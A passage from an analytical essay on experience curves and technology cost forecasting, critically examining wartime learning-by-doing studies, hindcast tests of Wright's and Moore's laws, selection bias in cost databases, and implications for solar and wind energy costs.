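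The team also had to estimate how much of each product American firms had made before the war. For aircraft, it put earlier production at about a fifth of the wartime total. If these estimates were off by a factor of two, the main conclusion would still hold, but if earlier experience had been a twentieth of the estimate, the trend would account for the whole fall in contract prices. The team did not make this correction in its original analysis of the labour data. Adding it partly brings back the problem Nordhaus found. For individual products, the correlation between exponents estimated with and without a trend drops from 0.37 to 0.16, which is above his 0.009 but not high.

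The wide variation between products also makes policy harder. In the contract data, adding a trend even reverses the sign of the experience effect for medical and chemical supplies. Lafond and colleagues therefore advise a government to check first whether a product's costs have fallen with experience. For most modern products, however, that check relies on the same correlation that Nordhaus showed to be unreliable.

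Lafond and colleagues also could not find monthly research spending for each product. Federal research grew very fast during the war, and if it lowered costs, the estimates for both experience and the trend would include some of its effect. They reply that military research was mostly aimed at better weapons, which may have made each unit more expensive. They accept that they cannot say whether experience lowered costs directly or through research that grew along with it. The difference matters to a government choosing between subsidising sales and funding research.

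Wartime factories mostly made large numbers of a fixed design, whereas many technologies that governments now support go through successive designs. The Oxford team acknowledges that this limits how far the wartime evidence applies to them. What's New Under the Sun sensibly advises expecting some reduction in cost from scaling up an existing production process, but not counting on it where the method of manufacture has to change completely.

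### Capital, scaling up and pressure on capacity

Labour hours per unit can also fall because workers have more machinery. Thompson examined this in a 2001 study of the shipyards that built Liberty cargo ships, a famous case of apparent learning. According to Lafond and colleagues, he collected better data on the yards' capital and found that most of the improvement came from extra capital, so earlier work had greatly overestimated learning by doing. The Oxford regressions do not measure capital. Their equation for labour hours assumes that firms' needs for capital and labour change at the same rate, which the team admits may be wrong for a wartime build-up. Learning rates are much lower in the two datasets that record costs or prices instead of hours. Capital may explain part of the gap, but the labour data also consist mainly of aircraft, which improved unusually fast.

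Extra capital does not explain every case. In *Learning by New Experiences*, Mishina studied Boeing's B-17 bomber plant in Seattle. Labour hours per airframe fell from 142,837 in September 1941 to 15,316 in August 1944, although 96% of the plant's wartime investment was in place by the end of 1942. The workers were not becoming more skilled either, because experienced men left and Boeing replaced them with people new to factory work. Mishina attributes the improvement to managers learning to move parts and half-finished aircraft through the building faster. Average production time per airframe fell from about a month and a half in late 1942 to half a month in 1944.

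An ordinary experience curve fits the B-17 data well, with a learning rate of 28%. But when production fell in late 1944, labour hours rose to 21,357 per airframe even though cumulative production was still growing. When Mishina's regression also included the plant's highest monthly output up to that point, cumulative production no longer had a detectable effect. He concludes that the learning came from scaling up production, and that repeating familiar work added little.

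Ross Thomson, an economist who commented on the study, doubted that it had cause and effect the right way round. Managers who had already learned how to speed up the plant would raise both output and productivity, so record output could be a result of learning. Lafond and colleagues reply that the B-17 pattern does not generalise to their larger dataset. The labour hours needed to build each Ford armoured car, for instance, kept falling after production declined.

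Ilzetzki (2023), in *Learning by Necessity*, also studies wartime aircraft but addresses causation more directly. He points out that the military gave orders to the plants it expected to deliver fastest, so a plant could accumulate experience because it was already improving. Standard learning regressions on his data show clear signs of this reverse causation. Lafond and colleagues concede that the hope of repeat orders weakens their argument for individual firms, though they think the rush to use all available capacity limited the government's choice. The objection matters most for their labour data, which give the strongest support for learning and consist largely of series for individual aircraft plants.

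Ilzetzki addresses this by using changes in military strategy. If commanders wanted more bombers, orders rose at every bomber plant, whether or not that plant was becoming more efficient. He predicts each production line's output from the national output of the same broad type of aircraft at all other plants, and uses only the predicted output to estimate the effect of demand. In the average plant, 1% more demand raised productivity by about a third of 1%. His productivity measure accounts for capital and how intensively plants used it, so extra machinery does not explain the result.

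Plants with high capacity utilisation at the start of the war had 60% to 100% more productivity growth in the year after a rise in demand than plants with more slack. Ilzetzki calls this "learning by necessity". The busier plants moved more work to outside suppliers and did more to keep absenteeism down, and he finds suggestive evidence that they were also quicker to adopt production-line methods. Boeing's plant fits this account, since it had been equipped to build 75 bombers a month and eventually built 362.

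Ilzetzki studied a single industry, while the Oxford team covered hundreds of products, but his evidence that demand caused the improvement is stronger. His findings support the team's main policy claim that government orders can lower costs, but they also give a reason to doubt that the experience curve can predict by how much. On the curve, a thousand extra units add the same experience whether the factories making them are overstretched or half idle. If Ilzetzki is right, a subsidy to an industry with plenty of spare capacity will reduce costs by less than the curve predicts.

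## Forecast tests on past technologies and the problem of selected data

The Oxford group's second defence of experience curves is that a rule can forecast well without identifying a cause, as a falling barometer does with rain. An investor who wants to know what solar panels will cost in ten years may not care how much of the cost decline production has caused, as long as the rule has worked before. Lafond and colleagues write that they use the name "Wright's law" partly to stay agnostic about the mechanism. The defence depends on the rule's record, which the group has measured with hindcasts. In a hindcast, the researcher makes a forecast using only the data available in some past year, then scores it against what happened next.

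### Three rounds of hindcasts

Nagy and colleagues compared six formulas on their 62 technologies, whose records run from 10 to 39 years. For each possible starting year, they fitted every formula to the earlier data and forecast all the later years. Wright's law had its narrow lead over Moore's law mainly at long horizons. A formula that used only annual production, and so represented economies of scale, did slightly worse at short horizons. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

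Formulas with more factors did worse. One of them combined cumulative production with a time trend, as Nordhaus had proposed. It fitted past data well but forecast so erratically that the team dropped it from the final comparison.

Suppose, for example, that a product's cost has fallen by 10% a year while cumulative production grew by 30% a year (both in logarithms), and that production caused the whole decline, so the true exponent is one third. A regression on both production and time could fit the same record with an exponent of 2 and a time trend that *raises* costs by 50% a year, because 50 − 2 × 30 is also −10. Slightly noisy data may well produce this kind of fit. If production growth then slows to 20%, the regression predicts that costs will rise by 10% a year, when they will actually fall by nearly 7%. A formula with one factor cannot make this mistake, so its better forecasts are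 not evidence that the missing factor is unimportant. The wartime data suggest that the time trend matters about as much as experience.

Farmer and Lafond tested Moore's law on 53 technologies. They used only six years of data for each forecast, which let them make 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. Lafond and colleagues then ran the same kind of test on experience curves, using 51 of those technologies. They used the actual figures for future production, which a real forecaster would not have, but the experience curve still only slightly outperformed Moore's law.

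### How wrong a forecast is likely to be

The later studies also predict the size of their own errors. Farmer and Lafond assume that the logarithm of cost follows a random walk with drift, meaning that it changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock, and that the shocks never fade. If the shocks have variance σ² and the forecaster estimates the drift from m past yearly changes, then the forecast error after τ years has variance

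σ²(τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from τ future shocks, each adding σ². The second comes from the estimated drift, which has variance σ²/m. An error in the drift repeats every year, so the resulting forecast error grows in proportion to τ and its variance in proportion to τ². When forecasters must also estimate σ² from the same few years, the expected squared error relative to that estimate is larger by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is 2 with five past changes.

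Farmer and Lafond had 33 yearly changes in solar panel prices, with a drift of −0.10 and a σ of 0.15. Panels cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. The central forecast for 2030, 17 years later, is 0.82 × e^(−1.7), or about 15 cents. The variance is 0.15² × (17 + 17²/33), or 0.58, which gives a standard deviation of 0.76. A 2030 price above the 2013 level would be more than two standard deviations above the central forecast and would have a probability of about 1%.

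The published figure is 5% because the mean squared errors in the hindcasts were about twice what the simple formula predicted. Farmer and Lafond therefore let part of each year's shock carry over into the next, and set the strength of this effect at 0.63, the value that best matched the errors. This raises the standard deviation for solar in 2030 to 1.03 and gives a 95% range of about 2 cents to $1.13.

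This one adjustment did not guarantee a good fit, but with it the formula matched the errors well at nearly all of the 20 horizons. However, when Farmer and Lafond estimated the carry-over directly from the cost data, they got only about 0.25, which was statistically inconsistent with the distribution of the errors. The higher figure may make up for something else the model lacks, such as occasional changes in trend. They say they cannot tell whether the model is correctly specified. They also found that beyond about 11 years, costs tended to fall more slowly than forecast, although few of the records are long enough to test this.

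The solar forecast has since had its first real test. Its central value for 2023 was about 30 cents per watt, or 34 cents in 2020 dollars. Baumgärtner (2025), in *Dynamic models for clean energy technology diffusion and improvement*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, puts the typical module cost in 2023 at 26 cents in 2020 dollars. The forecast was too high by about a third of a standard deviation. This is a good result, but it is a single case, and panels are now the smaller part of the cost of a solar farm. Baumgärtner finds that the balance of system, which is everything else needed to build the farm, can cost up to three and a half times as much as the panels.

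### Which technologies entered the data

All three hindcast studies draw mainly on a database that Béla Nagy and others built at the Santa Fe Institute from published sources. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten consecutive years of cost and production figures. This excluded any technology that its makers abandoned after six years, and one that never reached the market would have had no figures to include. Much of the chemical data comes from *Perspectives on Experience*, a 1972 Boston Consulting Group book about experience curves, which is unlikely to include products without such a curve.

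Farmer and Lafond then dropped 13 of their 66 technologies because costs had not fallen significantly at the 10% level, explaining that they were "interested in technologies that are improving". The 13 include crude oil, petrol, maize, cane sugar and nuclear power, whose cost rose by about 13% a year in logarithms. Lafond and colleagues started from the remaining 53 and dropped two more, one for lack of production data and the other because its production had not grown. Products with flat or shrinking production would have been especially useful, since they are the cases in which Wright's law and Moore's law give clearly different forecasts.

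This kind of selection distorts average rates of progress most. If 100 technologies had no trend, about ten would still pass a significance test at the 10% level by chance. With ten years of data and yearly shocks of 10%, those ten would seem to have been getting more than 5% cheaper each year, and their costs would then stop falling.

Luck alone cannot explain the group's data. In 36 of the original 66 series, the downward trend is so strong that chance would produce it in fewer than one in 200 trendless technologies, so it would take some 7,000 unrecorded failures to yield that many. The true number would be smaller, because persistent shocks make the trends look more significant than they are. Putting back the 13 known exclusions lowers the median rate of decline only from about 7% a year to about 6%. The more serious worry is technologies that nobody recorded, because their effect on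 the average is unknown.

This problem affects a solar power forecast less, because the forecast's drift comes from solar's own history. Farmer and Lafond used the other technologies only to estimate how wide the error range should be. When a product is too new to have much history, a forecaster has to rely more on other technologies, and average learning rates from the database would probably be too optimistic.

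Selection may also affect the error estimates, though less. Leaving out nuclear power does not necessarily make the method look better, since a model fitted to rising costs would have predicted further rises. Leaving out products whose costs fell and then rose again could hide large errors. Suppose a product's cost falls from 100 to 60 in six years and is back at 100 by year 15. A forecaster in year six would have extrapolated to about 28 for year 15. But Farmer and Lafond applied their significance test to each complete record, including the years they were going to forecast. This product shows no progress over the full 15 years, so the test would exclude it, and one of the method's largest errors would not be counted.

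The group has acknowledged the problem but only partly answered it. Lafond and colleagues warn that their sample is not representative and probably has a "strong sample bias". They also think that the traditional estimate of a 20% cost reduction per doubling came from a biased selection of early examples. Farmer and Lafond repeated their analysis 10,000 times with a random half of the technologies removed, and the errors grew in the same way. This shows that the result does not depend on a small group of technologies, but if the database contained only successes, every random half would too. Nagy and colleagues hope that with many datasets any biases will be random instead of systematic, but more data cannot remove a bias towards published successes.

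Baumgärtner goes further and calls experience curves "relatively robust to overfitting and selection bias" when there is enough historical data, citing Nagy and colleagues. Their study supports him on overfitting, but they did not test for selection bias, which would require cost records for technologies that failed. Such records might exist for products that firms sold for a few years and then withdrew. Even short series would help, since Farmer and Lafond needed only six years of data to make a forecast.

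### Cost floors and changes of trend

A technology that improved steadily for decades can still stop improving. Baumgärtner expects something like this for onshore wind. In a chapter written with Farmer, he splits the cost of electricity into its parts:

L = (I·C + O)/Y

Here I is the investment per kilowatt of capacity, C is the share of I that investors must recover each year, O is the yearly running cost, and Y is the electricity a kilowatt of capacity generates in a year. He then divides investment into the main equipment and the balance of system, which includes installation and permits.

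The costs of both parts of a solar investment have fallen by about 12% a year. Wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year, but the average balance-of-system cost for wind has not fallen in almost three decades. Baumgärtner and Farmer suggest that larger turbines are harder to install and that this cancels out what installers learn. If these trends continue, wind power will approach a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour and cost $43 to $52 in 2050, while solar power will keep getting cheaper.

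A floor of this kind is hard to see in a plot of the total cost, because the curve bends so gently that the bend is easy to mistake for noise. Suppose the turbine and the balance of system each cost $800 per kilowatt, and only the turbine gets cheaper, by 4% a year. The total falls by 2% in the first year, and 30 years later it is still falling by almost 1% a year.

The $35 floor is itself an extrapolation, because it depends on balance-of-system costs staying as flat as they have been so far. Those costs range from about $200 per kilowatt in some countries to $1,500 in others. In Baumgärtner's model, costs in expensive countries move towards the world average within several years. If those countries learned from the cheapest ones instead, the average would fall, and so would the floor.

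Baumgärtner also writes that no model has yet shown a statistically significant departure from Moore's or Wright's law in costs for any technology or period. The solar figures show why this is weaker evidence than it sounds. With 33 yearly changes and a σ of 0.15, the standard error of the drift is 0.026, so the 95% range for past progress runs from about 5% to 15% a year. If progress had halved to 5% in 2013, no amount of later data could have shown a statistically significant change, because the old rate might already have been 5%. Even a complete halt would typically take about 12 years to detect, or about 30 if shocks persist as strongly as Farmer and Lafond assume.

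Baumgärtner makes much the same argument against other researchers, who claim in several studies that the growth of solar and wind *deployment* is already slowing. He and his co-authors show that the data are too noisy to support that claim. By the same reasoning, noisy cost data cannot show that the old cost trends are continuing.

Comparing forecasts is a better guide than testing for breaks, and the group has a stronger case here. Baumgärtner says that energy models that assumed a floor for solar costs have repeatedly predicted prices that were too high. Farmer and Lafond say that experts' forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. Simple extrapolation would have done better for solar and probably for nuclear. But solar's success made such extrapolations famous, so it can't settle how well they perform on technologies in general.

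### What the forecasts imply for the energy transition

In *Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition* (2022), Rupert Way, Matthew Ives, Penny Mealy and Farmer used the method to estimate the cost of replacing fossil fuels. They modelled the costs of clean technologies using experience curves with random shocks, and fossil fuel costs as fluctuating around a long-run average. According to Baumgärtner's summary, they found that a fast transition would be cheaper than a slow one or none, even before counting the climate damage it avoids, and could save about $12 trillion in present value. He adds that renewable costs have so far typically stayed within the method's 95% ranges. This is not a demanding test when the ranges are as wide as the one for solar in 2030.

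The saving depends partly on whether deployment causes costs to fall. Suppose solar electricity costs $60 per megawatt-hour and fossil electricity $50, and solar gets 10% cheaper every year whatever anyone builds. Solar will become cheaper than fossil electricity in just under two years. A country that builds solar before then pays extra without making that happen sooner. It might gain by waiting longer still, because a solar farm runs for decades and locks in the construction costs of the year it was built. On an experience curve, costs fall as more solar is built, so early buyers lower the price for later ones, and it would stay at $60 if everyone waited. If costs fall mostly with time, the case for hurrying depends more on avoiding climate damage.

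The two rules have given similar forecasts so far because production has grown exponentially. Baumgärtner calculates that at present growth rates, solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036, so growth must slow before then. Moore's law gives a figure of about $3 per megawatt-hour for solar electricity in 2050, while Wright's law, with plausible deployment scenarios, gives a median of $12 to $15. The hindcasts are little help in choosing between these figures, because they come almost entirely from periods when production was growing steadily.

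A forecaster who uses Wright's law also has to forecast production. Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, do this with S-curves, which rise exponentially at first and then level off. Their 90% range for solar generation in 2050 is 18 to 290 petawatt-hours a year, with a median of 85, close to the world's total useful energy consumption today. The top of the range is 16 times the bottom, or four doublings. If cumulative production differed by the same ratio, then at a 23% learning rate panels would cost about a third as much at the top of the range as at the bottom, before accounting for random shocks to cost.
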